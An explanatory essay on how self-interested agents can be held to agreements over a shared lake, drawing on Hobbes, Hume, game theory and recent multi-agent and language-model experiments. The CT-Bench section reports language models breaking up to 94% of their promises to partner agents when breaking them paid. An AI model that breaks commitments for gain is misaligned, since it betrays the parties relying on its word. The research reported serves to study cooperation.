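# Commitments and social contracts among self-interested agents: enforcement, duration, penalties and exemptions

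## The shared-resource problem and what an agreement adds

A shared resource, such as a fishery or a pasture, is a stock that several agents draw on and that regrows if they leave enough of it behind. Economists call this a common-pool resource. *Mathematical Modeling of Common-Pool Resources* (Li, Liu and Tu, 2026) defines it as a resource where what one agent takes is no longer available to the others, and where keeping anyone out costs too much to be practical. People who depend on such a resource often try to save it by promising one another to take less. Game theorists, political philosophers and economists have long studied what could make self-interested agents keep such promises. A self-interested agent chooses whatever best serves its own goal. An agent may be a person, a firm or a state, and in recent experiments it is often a computer program or a language model.

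### Five agents and a lake

Five agents fish a lake that holds at most 100 fish. At the end of each round, the remaining fish double in number, up to 100. Each agent needs 7 fish a round to survive. It has no savings, so an agent that catches 6 dies no matter how many it caught in earlier rounds. Extra fish still have value (the agent can sell them, for example), but they don't help it survive later rounds. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) used nearly the same lake in GovSim, a simulation for language models. The survival requirement of 7 fish comes from *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026), where agents do have savings to cover a bad round.

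If the five agents together catch 50 fish, 50 remain, and the lake is full again when the next round opens. This is the largest catch they can sustain. A catch of 60 leaves 40 fish, which grow back only to 80, while a catch of 40 leaves 60 fish and room for only 40 young. The sustainable share is therefore 10 fish each, 3 more than each agent needs. Li and colleagues describe the same pattern in the standard fishery model, where growth peaks when the stock is half of what the water can hold.

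Suppose the five have promised to take 10 each and one of them takes 30. From the next round on, nobody cheats, and all five cut back to the bare minimum of 7.

| Round | Fish at the start | Total catch | Fish left in the water |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 70 (one takes 30, four take 10) | 30 |
| 2 | 60 | 35 (7 each) | 25 |
| 3 | 50 | 35 (7 each) | 15 |
| 4 | 30 | 35 needed, 30 available | someone starves |

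The group cannot save itself by holding the stock at 60, because that would mean catching only 30 fish, or 6 each. The break-even point is 70 fish, because five agents on minimum rations of 7 each eat 35 and the remaining 35 double to 70 again. On the same rations, a stock above 70 grows, while one below 70 shrinks by a little more each round. To bring the stock from 60 back to 70, the agents would have to live on 5 fish each for one round, which none of them would survive.

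A smaller breach does far less harm. If the cheat takes 20, the next round opens with 80 fish, and two rounds of minimum rations refill the lake. If it takes 25, the next round opens with 70, and the stock stays there as long as everyone eats the minimum. If it takes more than 25, at least one agent eventually dies, and waiting increases the number of deaths, because the lake can feed four agents indefinitely from a stock of 60, three from 50, and only two from 30.

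An agent is under survival pressure if it may die unless it soon gets enough of the resource. In this case, one breach put all five agents under survival pressure, including the four who kept their word. A promise of 5 fish each for a single round would repair the damage, but any agent that kept it would die. Survival pressure therefore makes later promises harder to keep, regardless of the agents' character.

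### Why taking more pays

*The Tragedy of the Commons* (Hardin, 1968) gives the best-known account of why agents overuse what they share. A herdsman who puts one more animal on an open pasture gets nearly the whole gain, +1, while all the herdsmen share the loss from overgrazing, so he bears only a fraction of −1. The same reasoning applies to the lake. An agent that catches a fish now gets one fish. If it leaves the fish in the water and there is room, the one fish becomes two, but five agents will be fishing for those two, so the agent that held back can expect two-fifths of a fish.

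A two-round version makes this exact. In the first round each agent takes either 10 or 20. In the second round, which is the last, the five split whatever the lake holds. Leaving survival aside for a moment and counting only fish, one agent's total over the two rounds is:

| How many of the other four take 20 | Total if this agent takes 10 | Total if this agent takes 20 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 36 |
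| One | 26 | 32 |
| Two | 22 | 28 |
| Three | 18 | 24 |
| Four | 14 | 20 |

Taking 20 leaves the agent 6 fish better off on every line. It gains 10 fish at once and loses 4 later, its fifth of the 20 fish that would otherwise have been there. All five agents can work this out, so they all take 20 and finish with 20 fish each, instead of the 30 each they would have had if all had held back.

Game theorists call this structure the Prisoner's Dilemma. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised such puzzles in 1950 at the Rand Corporation, and Albert Tucker added the story about prisoners and the name. The outcome in which everyone takes 20 is an equilibrium, meaning that no agent gains by changing its strategy alone. An equilibrium need not be good for the agents in it. Universal restraint is not an equilibrium, because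 each agent could add 6 fish to its total by taking more while the others hold back.

The need to survive changes one line of the table. If exactly three of the others take 20, an agent that takes 10 leaves enough for 8 fish each in the second round. If it takes 20 instead, that share falls to 4 and everyone starves, including that agent. An agent that knew exactly three others were taking 20 would take 10, but the agents choose at the same time, so none of them can know this.

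Patience does not help either, at least over two rounds. Economists measure it with a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the weight of a payoff next round relative to the same payoff now. At 0.5, ten fish next round count for as much as five now. In the two-round game, an agent that takes the extra catch gains 10 fish now and loses 4 next round, a loss weighted by the discount factor. Even an agent with a factor of 1, which values both rounds equally, therefore comes out ahead by taking it.

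A sole owner, by contrast, keeps all the growth. While the stock is below its ceiling, a fish left in the water becomes two, so the owner does better to leave it whenever the discount factor is above one half. Below one half, even a sole owner empties the lake. Li and colleagues similarly argue that in real fisheries, an owner whose money grows faster elsewhere than the fish stock does may do best by liquidating the stock. Impatience alone can therefore cause overuse. Sharing leads patient agents to overuse the resource too, and the problem worsens as the group grows, because each of N agents bears only 1/N of the damage it does.

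Restraint can leave an agent better off over several rounds. If the lake has room, a fish left alone for three rounds becomes eight, and an agent's one-fifth share is 1.6 fish, more than the one it gave up. But the other four agents must also leave the fish alone for all three rounds, and nothing so far gives them a reason to. An agent under survival pressure has less reason than most to wait. If it has a one in two chance of surviving to the next round, it should value a fish next round at no more than half a fish now, however patient it is.

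### Promises, commitments and contracts

Suppose the five meet on the shore before the first round and agree to take 10 each. The agreement doesn't change any figure in the table. It is a bare promise, which game theorists call cheap talk because making or breaking it has no direct effect on anyone's payoff. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* illustrates the weakness with two people who agree to help build each other's houses. Once the first house is built, its owner can break the agreement and keep the benefit of the other's labour without giving any in return.

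*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) calls the inability to make credible promises or threats a commitment problem and separates it from a lack of information. The agents on the shore may understand the lake and one another perfectly and still end up with 20 fish each. To escape, they need a commitment, which is a promise about future actions backed by something that makes keeping it more attractive or breaking it impossible. The paper distinguishes "soft" commitments, which change an agent's incentives, from "hard" ones, which remove options. A fine of 7 fish for taking 20 would be soft. It reduces the 36 in the top line of the table to 29, less than the 30 that restraint brings, and it makes restraint the better choice on every other line too. A net that holds only 10 fish would be hard. In a story retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Cortez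 also made a hard commitment when he burned the ships that had brought his soldiers to Mexico, leaving them no way to retreat.

Commitments also differ in whether they depend on what others do. An agent that binds itself to take 10 fish whatever the others do only makes it safer for the other four to overfish. Suppose instead that four agents bind themselves to take 10 if all the others do, and 20 otherwise. The fifth then gets 30 fish if it holds back and 20 if it doesn't, so self-interest is enough to make it hold back. Dafoe and colleagues give the political example of US states that have committed to award their electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote once enough other states make the same commitment. They also observe that a single party can rarely construct such a conditional commitment by itself. In the lake example, the agents would need a device that reads everyone's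 choice before any catch becomes final.

A contract is an agreement with stated terms, enforced by a mechanism that does not depend on the parties' later choices, such as a court or program code. If the four honest agents have only threatened to fine a cheat, they must still want to do so after the breach, when collecting the fine may cost them more than it brings in. Under a contract, the mechanism imposes the fine whether or not the agents still want to collect it.

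### What the parties owe each other

Computer scientists who design systems of many independent programs have a compact notation for who owes what to whom. Singh (1999), in *An ontology for commitments in multiagent systems*, called the agent that owes something the debtor and the agent to which it is due the creditor. In the later version that Chopra and Singh (2012), in *Interaction-Oriented Software Engineering*, use, a commitment has the form

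C(x, y, r, u)

where x is the debtor, y the creditor, r a condition and u what x owes once r is true. Their worked example is a doctor who must send a list of free appointments if a patient asks for one. For two of the agents at the lake, A and B, the entry would read C(A, B, B takes at most 10, A takes at most 10), and B would owe A the mirror image.

In *Commitments in multiagent systems*, Singh calls such a commitment "detached" once its condition is true and "discharged" once the debtor has delivered. A commitment that is detached but never discharged is violated. The two events can happen in either order, which suits the lake, where A and B fish at the same time and can compare catches only afterwards. A must therefore decide how much to take before it knows whether it owes B anything.

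This notation records a public fact about two parties and leaves out their intentions. Singh's example is an airline that sells 120 tickets for 100 seats. It is committed to all 120 passengers but cannot have the goal of boarding them all. If everyone turns up, it compensates the 20 it leaves behind, and overbooking is still profitable on average. An agent at the lake could likewise accept a limit of 10 while fully expecting to take 30 and pay. Something other than the agent's intentions therefore has to back the commitment. Singh's 1999 definition assigns this role to a "context group" to which both debtor and creditor belong. The group's norms apply to them, and it settles their disputes. His later example is eBay, which might penalise a seller who fails to ship.

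An agreement about a shared resource needs more detail than the four places of the formula provide. Its core is a limit, such as 10 fish per agent per round, but that limit is right only when the lake is full. If the lake holds 60 fish and five agents each take 10, only 10 remain and the next round opens with 20, so keeping the agreement ruins them all. A condition can prevent this, for instance by applying the limit of 10 only when a round opens with 100 fish and setting a lower limit when there are fewer. Economists call a contract incomplete when its terms do not distinguish between all the situations that may later matter, and a flat limit of 10 is incomplete because it does not vary with the number of fish in the lake.

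The duration is how long the limit binds. Singh's 1999 definition left time out for simplicity, but a limit that runs for five rounds differs in kind from a debt that one payment settles. Telang, Singh and Yorke-Smith, in *Maintenance of Social Commitments in Multiagent Systems*, call a promise to keep a condition true a maintenance commitment. An agent must stay within the limit for all five rounds to discharge such a commitment, and exceeding it in any round breaks the commitment.

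The penalty is what an agent loses by breaching the agreement. It may be a fine, compensation to the others, or exclusion from the resource for some rounds or permanently. If agents can't save fish between rounds, an agent excluded from the lake for even one round dies. A fine can remove the profit from a breach, but it doesn't restore the stock. If the agent that caught 30 fish has to give up its surplus of 20, those fish are still dead and the next round still starts with 60.

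Exemptions take two forms that are easily confused. An exemption from the limit means that the promise to take less stops applying to an agent in some stated condition, such as near-starvation, so the agent commits no breach by taking what it needs. An exemption from punishment leaves the promise in force, but the others punish a breach lightly or not at all. An escape clause resembles the first form. It lets a party suspend its duty for a time, usually by giving something up or proving hardship. Singh held that the clauses for revoking a commitment matter as much as the conditions for satisfying it, and he distinguished two ways to end one. The debtor may cancel it, within whatever limits the agreement and the group set, or the creditor or the group may release the debtor. Much of the disagreement over starving agents is about whether they should be able to cancel their own commitments or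 need others to release them.

### Four views and three disputed terms

Writers on the subject give four main explanations for what makes the agents keep to 10. The first is an outside enforcer. Thomas Hobbes wanted a government with the power to punish anyone who breaks a promise, and Hardin recommended "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon" by most of the people it affects. The second comes from theorists of repeated games, who argue that agents who will meet again need no such power, because cheating today can end the others' cooperation in every later round. The third is that users watch and punish one another, which Elinor Ostrom's field studies of communities that manage their own fisheries, forests and water support. The fourth is the agents' own preferences. An agent that cares what happens to the other four, or simply dislikes breaking its word, has different payoffs from those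 in the table.

These views differ on the agreement's penalties, duration and exemptions. How heavy a penalty should be depends on who has to impose it. The fine in the two-round game had to exceed 6 fish. An outside enforcer could set it at 60, but neighbours who must collect it themselves may be unwilling to impose even a much smaller fine. A long agreement gives each agent more future cooperation to lose, but it also ties everyone to numbers chosen for a lake that may have changed. Excusing an agent that will die if it keeps its promise gives every agent a reason to appear hungry. The exemption may also save that agent's life at the expense of the other four, who are perhaps only a round or two from the same position.

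## The view that agreements need an outside enforcer

### The risk of going first

Two agents who swap a fish for a coin at the same moment don't need to trust each other, because neither risks ending up with nothing. In *Leviathan*, his 1651 book on why people need a government, Hobbes focused on agreements in which at least one side delivers later, which he called covenants. A promise among agents to take 10 fish a round for several rounds is a covenant in which every agent has to trust the others, because each holds back now in return for restraint that the others still owe it.

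Hobbes held that when no power stands over the parties, any reasonable suspicion voids a covenant. Whoever performs first has no assurance that the other will perform afterwards, since words are too weak to restrain ambition, greed and anger in people who have no punishment to fear. The argument applies even when some parties are honest. Without a common judge, each party decides for itself whether its fears are reasonable, so an agent that would take 10 if it knew its four neighbours were honest may take 20 because it cannot tell. He thought people have good reason to want peace and to keep their promises, but that anyone who does so where nobody else does only exposes himself to exploitation. An enforcer therefore makes cheating unprofitable and lets agents who never meant to cheat stop worrying about the rest.

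Hobbes considered what else might hold people to their word. He thought pride in keeping promises was too rare to rely on, especially among people who pursue wealth or power. An oath, in his view, works only on those who fear the God they swear by, and it adds nothing to what they already owe. That left the fear of other people, which is why he wrote that "covenants, without the sword, are but words". He added that the punishment must be greater than the benefit people expect from breaking the covenant. In the two-round lake game, that means a penalty of more than 6 fish.

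Hobbes attributes the obvious objection to a "fool", who asks why anyone should keep a covenant when breaking it pays. Hobbes barely mentions a sovereign in his answer. He argues that nobody can survive alone where everyone is an enemy, so everyone needs allies. A person who openly thinks it reasonable to deceive his allies can find a place among them only through their mistake. Since it is foolish to stake one's life on other people's mistakes, breaking a covenant is unreasonable even when it happens to succeed.

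In this reply Hobbes conceded something to the rival views, because the threat of exclusion by equals takes the place of an outside enforcer. He limited the reply to cases where the other party has already performed or where some power can compel performance, and he did not think that mutual protection could sustain a whole society. He thought small groups were too easy to overrun. In large ones, members who each followed their own judgment would get in one another's way, and they would turn on each other once they lacked a common enemy. He therefore thought it was not enough to accept a common ruler for a single battle or war.

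### An enforcer that also eats

Hobbes wanted everyone to hand over the right of governing themselves to one man or one assembly, on condition that everyone else did the same. But that agreement is itself a covenant, and the parties make it before there is anyone to enforce it. A defender can partly answer this by saying that founding a government takes one act of trust, whereas restraint at the lake takes a new one every round. Even so, whoever lays down his weapons first is still exposed. Hobbes also described a way to establish a government without trust, in which a conqueror spares the defeated on condition that they obey.

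In Hobbes's formula, the subjects make promises to each other but the ruler makes none, so nothing in the agreement restrains the ruler. Hobbes was stricter about this danger when he wrote about arbitrators. He held that nobody is fit to judge his own cause, and that nobody who stands to gain more if one side wins should judge a dispute, because that gain is in effect a bribe. An enforcer that eats from the lake has a stake in the disputes it judges, so it fails this test.

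An enforcer could take a large share of the catch. The lake can yield 50 fish a round and the five agents need 35, so the enforcer could keep 15 every round without anyone starving. If the alternative is an empty lake, all five agents are better off giving up those fish. The argument therefore explains why self-interested agents would accept an enforcer, but it gives them no reason to expect that the enforcer will take only a little.

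Two simulations tested the idea with artificial agents. In one, from the Harvard undergraduate thesis *Escaping the State of Nature* (Long, 2019), learning programs voted by majority for a sovereign that then altered their rewards. They became much better than ordinary learners at finding the cooperative strategy. But Long also enabled them to take account of how their opponents learn, so the sovereign may not account for all of the improvement. The sovereign was also a rule in the program, with no interests of its own.

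In *Artificial Leviathan* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2024), a simulation run with language models, the enforcer came from among the agents. Nine agents started with 2 units of food and 10 of land each, and could farm, trade or rob one another. At first they robbed, but over time they gave way to stronger agents in return for protection, until all the others deferred to one agent and the group lived in peace. This outcome closely matches Hobbes's account but is weak evidence for it, because Dai and colleagues had written a desire for peace and stability into the agents' instructions, and the models' training text very probably included the story of *Leviathan*.

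### Adding a contract to the game

Other researchers assume an enforcer without appetite, such as program code that carries out the terms automatically, and ask what agents could achieve with it. Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Get It in Writing*, gave the idea a general form. They start from any game that moves from state to state (at the lake, the state is the number of fish) and pays each agent a reward in every round. Before the first round they insert a contracting stage. One designated agent proposes a contract, and all the agents accept or reject it. A single rejection kills the proposal, and the agents then play the original game. If all accept, the contract stays in force, and the agents' rewards become

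R′(s, a) = R(s, a) + θ(s, a)

where s is the state, a lists what every agent does, R gives the original rewards and θ gives the transfers that the contract prescribes. The transfers add up to zero, so the contract moves reward between agents and creates none. It may also include a one-off payment on signing. The agents remain free to take any action they like. Within the model nobody can break a contract, because an agent that overfishes and pays has done what the terms require.

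In the two-round lake game, suppose that any agent taking 20 in the first round must pay 8 fish, 2 to each of the other four. Its total over the two rounds becomes:

| How many of the other four take 20 | Total if this agent takes 10 | Total if this agent takes 20 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 28 |
| One | 28 | 26 |
| Two | 26 | 24 |
| Three | 24 | 22 |
| Four | 22 | 20 |

Without the contract, an agent gained 6 fish by taking 20 rather than 10, whatever the others did. With the contract, it loses 2 by doing so, so each agent does best to take 10. All five should be willing to sign, since they expect 20 fish each without the contract and 30 with it. The payment also partly compensates the victims. An honest agent with one cheating neighbour ends up with 28 fish instead of 26, but it would have had 30 if nobody had cheated.

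If agents need 7 fish a round to live, the timing of the 8-fish penalty can determine whether a cheat survives. A cheat that pays out of its first catch of 20 keeps at least 12. If the enforcer waits until the second round, a lone cheat can still pay and survive, because its share of the lake is then 16. But if there are two cheats, both starve, because each catches 12, pays 8 and receives 2 from the other, which leaves 6.

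Voluntary gifts would not have the same effect. An agent can promise to reward its neighbours for holding back, but once they have done so it has no reason to hand anything over. Christoffersen and colleagues cite an earlier proof that merely letting agents give rewards away does not change a game's equilibria. The agents change their behaviour because the transfer is certain before anyone fishes.

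### The theorem and the proposer's share

Their main theorem states that if the proposer can choose from a wide enough range of contracts, every subgame-perfect equilibrium of the extended game produces the highest total reward that the original game allows. A subgame-perfect equilibrium remains an equilibrium from every point the game could reach, which rules out empty threats. For example, an agent might threaten to overfish even under a contract that makes restraint more profitable, but it would not carry out the threat once the contract was in force.

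The lake example shows how the proof works. The best total over two rounds is 150 fish, and without a contract each agent gets 20. The proposer can get at most 150 − 4 × 20 = 70, because otherwise at least one of the other four would get less than 20 and reject the contract. It can reach 70 by proposing a contract that makes overfishing unprofitable and requires each of the others to give it 10 fish from the second catch as a signing fee. The other four then get 20 fish each whether they accept or not. If they refused out of indifference, the proposer could lower the fee by a fraction of a fish to make accepting strictly better. Any contract that wastes fish leaves less to share, so the proposer would not choose one.

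One step of this argument is weaker than it looks because it treats each agent's acceptance as decisive. If an agent expects a neighbour to reject the contract, its own acceptance changes nothing, so it loses nothing by rejecting too. Universal refusal can therefore be stable even though everyone would be better off signing. Ruling this out requires assuming that each agent accepts any contract that would benefit it if its own vote were decisive.

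The proof also uses very large fines. Its penalty for any deviation is R_max/(1 − γ), where R_max is the largest reward possible in one round and γ is the discount factor. This is the most an agent could earn in the whole game. For a lake of 100 fish and a discount factor of 0.9, the fine is 1,000 fish, more than any agent will ever have. The proof uses fines this large for convenience, and a fine of 8 is enough in the two-round game. But the lake example shows that a contract that works in theory may set a fine no agent can pay.

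The outcome is efficient but very unequal: the proposer gets 70 fish and the others get 20 each, the same as they would have had without an agreement. Christoffersen and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest limiting the size of transfers, though this might reduce the total. Letting several agents propose in turn would seem fairer, but the theorem would no longer hold. An agent that expects to receive a proposal later may first steer the game into a state that raises its payoff from refusing, so that the next proposer must offer it more, and anything wasted in doing so is a loss to the group.

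### What the enforcer has to see

The theorem assumes that the contract can depend on the state and on everyone's actions. A simpler contract, based only on the states before and after each round, is enough if the new state always shows who departed from the plan. The lake does not meet this condition. If the second round opens with 80 fish instead of 100, everyone knows that one of the five took 10 too many, but not which one.

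The contract also cannot fine all five agents when the stock is low, because its transfers must add up to zero and any fine one agent pays must go to another. An outside enforcer that kept the money could fine the whole group, but it would then profit from every breach it reported, even false ones. Someone therefore has to count each agent's catch. Hobbes distinguished two questions for a judge, whether the act took place and whether it broke the rules. For the first, he could only recommend giving weight to third-party testimony.

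Contracts to share earnings reduce the need to judge individual acts. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) studied agents that agree once, before play begins, to give away a fixed proportion of whatever they later earn. Willis and colleagues argue that contracts about specific actions are hard to write because the parties must consider every combination of actions in every state. When agents share earnings, an agent that harms the others also reduces the payments it receives from them.

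At the lake, overfishing becomes a loss only if each agent has to give away more than 60% of its fish, split equally among the other four. At exactly 60%, an agent that takes 20 keeps 14.4 of its 36 fish and receives 15.6 from its neighbours, for a total of 30, the same as if it had held back. The enforcer no longer has to decide which catches were excessive, but it still has to know how large they were, and an agent can still hide fish. Willis and colleagues leave open how the agents bind themselves to give the fish away.

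### Agents that learn to contract

Agents may not find the equilibria that a theorem describes. Christoffersen and colleagues tested whether they do using reinforcement learning, in which programs improve by trial and error according to the reward they receive. They trained groups of two, four and eight agents on several games. The game most like the lake example is Harvest, where agents eat apples that grow back faster when other apples are nearby. Under the contract, an agent that ate an apple with fewer than four neighbouring apples had to pay the others between 0 and 10 units, where an apple was worth 1. The researchers wrote this rule, and the agents negotiated only the amount.

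With a standard learning method, the agents found good contracts in the simplest games but often failed to in the larger versions of Harvest and of Cleanup, where apples grow only if somebody cleans a river. An agent can hardly judge a contract before it has learned how everyone will behave under it. The agents therefore first learned to act under randomly chosen contracts. That behaviour was then frozen while they learned which contracts to propose and accept. With this method, their total reward in the complex games almost always matched or exceeded that of a single program controlling all the agents. The exception was Harvest with two agents, where the field was so large that they hardly got in each other's way, and agents trained separately without contracts did best.

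These results depend on a well-chosen set of contracts. The original experiments reported full cooperation in a two-player Prisoner's Dilemma, but when Zhu, Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues (2025) ran the same method on that game in *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, the agents ended up defecting. Zhu and colleagues attributed the failure to the lack of hand-crafted rules and of a specific choice of contracts to negotiate over.

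Their alternative, Differentiable Commitment Learning, removes options instead of attaching payments to them as a contract would. In each round, every agent announces what it intends to do, sees what the others have announced and decides whether to commit. If all commit, the program running the game carries out the announced actions. If even one declines, all of them act freely. At the lake, each of the five would name a catch, and the program would enforce those catches only if all five committed. No one has to hand over fish, so the method suits settings where agents have nothing to pay with.

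The name refers to how the agents learn, which is by tracing how a change in their own proposal would affect the others' willingness to commit and, through that, their own reward. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents learned to propose cooperation and commit to it almost every time. They defected when no joint commitment was in force. They also learned to refuse to commit when the other agent announced that it would defect, so a partner could not exploit them by committing to a bad plan.

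A harder test was a 16-round game in which one player gains 2 only if the other loses 1, and no single-round deal can benefit both. When Zhu and colleagues let the agents commit to several rounds at a time, the agents learned to take turns, which brings each of them 8 points over 16 rounds. The agent that gives way first is in the position Hobbes described, but the binding commitment protects it. The method also worked for groups of up to ten in a game about paying into a common pot, with more than 99% of joint proposals accepted. In those runs, however, training penalised proposals that would leave anyone worse off, so the agents' own payoffs were not their only incentive to make acceptable offers.

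### Promises between language models

*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) introduces a more demanding test, CT-Bench, in which language models write their own terms. Two copies of the same model each try to cross a board of 16 squares, most of them red or blue. To step on a square, a player must use a chip of that colour. Each player has two green chips, and the rest of its chips are all one colour. A player scores 20 points plus 5 for each chip it has left if it reaches the far corner, and nothing if it doesn't. Players can promise to use their own chips for each other's later steps, but they can refuse when the time comes.

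Across six models, players failed to keep 32% of these promises, ranging from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen-3-30B. Some failures may reflect a lack of chips, but certain boards gave one player a clear incentive to break its promises. When both squares next to the goal had the same colour, that player could secure its own route and then no longer needed its partner. Players in this position broke 30% of their promises, but only 21% when a contract could give them a share of the points their partner earned by finishing.

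The researchers then let the players negotiate a contract before the first move. In one version, a separate model acting as judge turned the agreement into a list of squares, stating which player would give the other a chip for each one. Once both players had approved the list, software moved the chips automatically. In another version, the judge made no list but reread the whole negotiation at every move and decided whether the agreement covered that move. On boards where each player needed exactly two chips from the other, both finished in 61% of games without a contract, 79% with the contract carried out by software and 46% with the contract left in ordinary language.

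The judge wrongly approved only three of the 1,155 moves it ruled were covered by a contract, so poor enforcement does not explain the last figure. Less generous terms do not explain it either, since players in both versions used about 1.3 covered squares each. They needed 2, so most pairs still had to make further deals during the game. Under the ordinary-language contract they proposed 1.4 such deals per game, compared with 3.0 under the coded one, and accepted half as many. They cited the existing contract in 94% of refusals, compared with 74% under the coded one. Players with the ordinary-language contract behaved as if it had settled everything. One likely reason is that missing squares are easier to notice in a list than in a friendly conversation that ends in agreement.

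The experiment also roughly tests Hobbes's distinction between exchange on the spot and exchange on trust. In a second version of the game, players swapped chips directly, so nobody had to wait for the other to perform. Across all boards, coded contracts raised the share of games in which both players finished from 60% to 79% in the version that relied on promises, but only from 65% to 71% in the direct-swap version. The comparison is imprecise because most models played each board only once, but it fits Hobbes's view that enforcement matters more when one party has to perform first.

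Coded enforcement was also harsh. A player that owed a chip under the contract and no longer had one immediately scored zero, whether it had wasted its chips or miscounted them. Hobbes was more lenient. He wrote that if a promise turns out to be impossible to keep, the debtor owes its value instead, and if that is impossible too, an honest effort to do as much as possible.

Some boards allowed one player to reach the goal alone while the other needed help. Coded contracts raised the weaker player's average score by 68% and did not significantly change the stronger player's. This reduces inequality but gives the stronger player little reason to sign. Contracts about points produced the opposite pattern, and on 39% of these boards they entitled only one player to receive anything from the other. The researchers also varied whether players could see each other's position while negotiating such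 contracts. With GPT-4.1, the stronger player secured a net 12.9 points when positions were visible and 5.1 when they were hidden. An enforcer needs information about the parties, but the same information helps the stronger party negotiate better terms.

### Contracts compared with the alternatives

None of this yet shows that an outside enforcer is necessary, because agents might manage as well without one. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares the alternatives. Six language models released in 2024 and 2025, each told to maximise its own points, played four games against one another in every combination. The games were the Prisoner's Dilemma; a three-player game about paying into a common pot; a trust game, in which one player invests and the other decides whether to share the returns; and the traveler's dilemma, in which two players each name a price and whoever names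 the lower price gains at the other's expense.

The models played each game first without aids to cooperation and then with different ones. Under repetition, the same players met again with a probability of 0.8 after each round, for an average of five rounds, and could see the results of the last three. Under reputation, players changed partners every round and saw either their new partner's record alone or also the records of that partner's earlier partners. A mediator was a published plan that acted for every player who delegated to it, for example by cooperating if everyone had delegated and defecting otherwise. Contracts were payments between players that depended on their actions. For mediators and contracts, each model drafted a proposal and the players voted on which to use.

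The averages below are on a scale where 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column gives the result of a simulated selection process in which models that scored above average became more common over 1,000 steps. Tewolde and colleagues could not meaningfully apply this process to reputation.

| Aid to cooperation | Average, all six models equally common | Average after selection |
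|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.32 | not computed |
| Reputation, with earlier partners' records | 0.23 | not computed |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Contracts did best in the mixed population, and they did not depend on the models being kind. The models most often explained their decisions by their own payoff and the equilibrium of the game. One competent drafter was often enough, since the players could vote for its proposal and ignore the rest. In the common-pot game, 94% of the proposed contracts made cooperation at least as good as defection for every player, whatever the others did. The trust game was harder, and most models achieved this only half to two-thirds of the time.

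Individual models varied widely around the average of 0.80. The two versions of Gemini 3 Flash scored 1.06 and 1.14 under contracts, more than they would have scored under universal cooperation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.56 and GPT-4o 0.45. Contracts let some models get more than an equal share of the gains, much as the proposer does in the theorem.

Tewolde and colleagues also proved that each of these aids can support cooperation as an equilibrium, provided that repeated games are likely enough to continue and that reputation includes the records of earlier partners. Everyone defecting is also an equilibrium, and under contracts this means everyone refuses to sign. The differences in the middle column therefore come from how well these particular models handled each arrangement. GPT-4o, for instance, sometimes identified delegating to the mediator as its best choice but still chose at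 random to stay unpredictable.

Selection removed most of those differences. Once the weaker players had become rare, repetition alone reached 0.99, practically the same as contracts, without a mediator or enforceable payments. An outside enforcer made the most difference while the population still included models that played repeated games badly.

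## The view that repeated dealings make agreements enforce themselves

### Hume's two farmers

In the CoopEval experiment, the models that survived selection cooperated almost fully when they met repeatedly, without a judge or a contract. David Hume explained in 1740 how this could happen. In book 3 of *A Treatise of Human Nature*, two farmers who feel no kindness for each other have corn that ripens a day apart, and each needs the other's help to harvest it. If the farmer who gets help first has no reason to return it, his neighbour will foresee this and not help, and both will lose.

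Hume's solution is that the farmer who got help today gives it tomorrow because he will want help with later harvests, from this neighbour or from others. A promise, on this account, is a form of words that exposes the speaker to "the penalty of never being trusted again" if he breaks it. Hobbes had used a similar threat in his answer to the fool, but he thought it too weak to hold a society together. Hume thought that promises came before government and did not get their force from it.

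Enforcement through repeated dealings has advantages over an outside enforcer. The parties don't have to support a ruler or keep watch on one, and the threat of losing future cooperation works even between parties with no court above them, such as states. The penalty also grows with the value of the agreement, because a party that cheats loses more when it benefited more from the others' restraint.

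### The folk theorem

Game theorists have a general version of Hume's argument, called the folk theorem because it circulated among them long before anyone published it. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, proved a strong form. The agents play the same game round after round, see what everyone did, and know of no last round. If agent i receives π(0), π(1), π(2) and so on, and its discount factor is d, its average payoff is

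v_i = (1 − d) × [π(0) + dπ(1) + d²π(2) + …]

The factor (1 − d) turns the total into an average per round, so that 10 fish in every round give an average of 10. Let m_i be the lowest payoff that the other agents can force on agent i when i defends itself as well as it can. Suppose the agents can jointly reach average payoffs v_i, with v_i > m_i for every agent. By the theorem, there is then a number d* below 1 such that, whenever d is at least d*, some subgame-perfect equilibrium gives the agents those payoffs.

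The proof has to show that agents will be willing to punish a cheat. Everyone follows the agreed plan until some agent departs from it. The others then hold that agent to its minimum payoff for long enough to wipe out its gain. Since punishing may lower their own payoffs, they afterwards move to a plan that treats them slightly better than it treats the cheat. An agent that refuses to join in the punishment is punished next. With three or more agents, the proof therefore requires a way to reward one agent without rewarding all the others equally.

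### How patient the agents must be

At the lake, suppose that the five have promised to take 10 fish each, that a boat carries at most 30, and that the others will bar anyone who breaks the promise from the lake for good. An agent that keeps its promise gets

10 + 10d + 10d² + … = 10/(1 − d)

An agent that breaks the promise gets 30 fish now and nothing later. An agent that keeps it gets 10 fish every round, which are worth 10/(1 − d) fish now, where d is the present value of one fish received next round. Keeping the promise is at least as good as breaking it when 10/(1 − d) is at least 30, so d must be at least 2/3. At that threshold, ten fish next round are worth about 6.7 fish now.

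The threshold depends on how much a cheat can carry away and on what the others do about it:

| Catch of the cheat | Response of the others | Lowest discount factor at which the promise holds |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | Permanent exclusion | 0.50 |
| 30 | Permanent exclusion | 0.67 |
| 60 (all that the other four leave) | Permanent exclusion | 0.83 |
| 30 | All five fish the lake empty | 0.74 |

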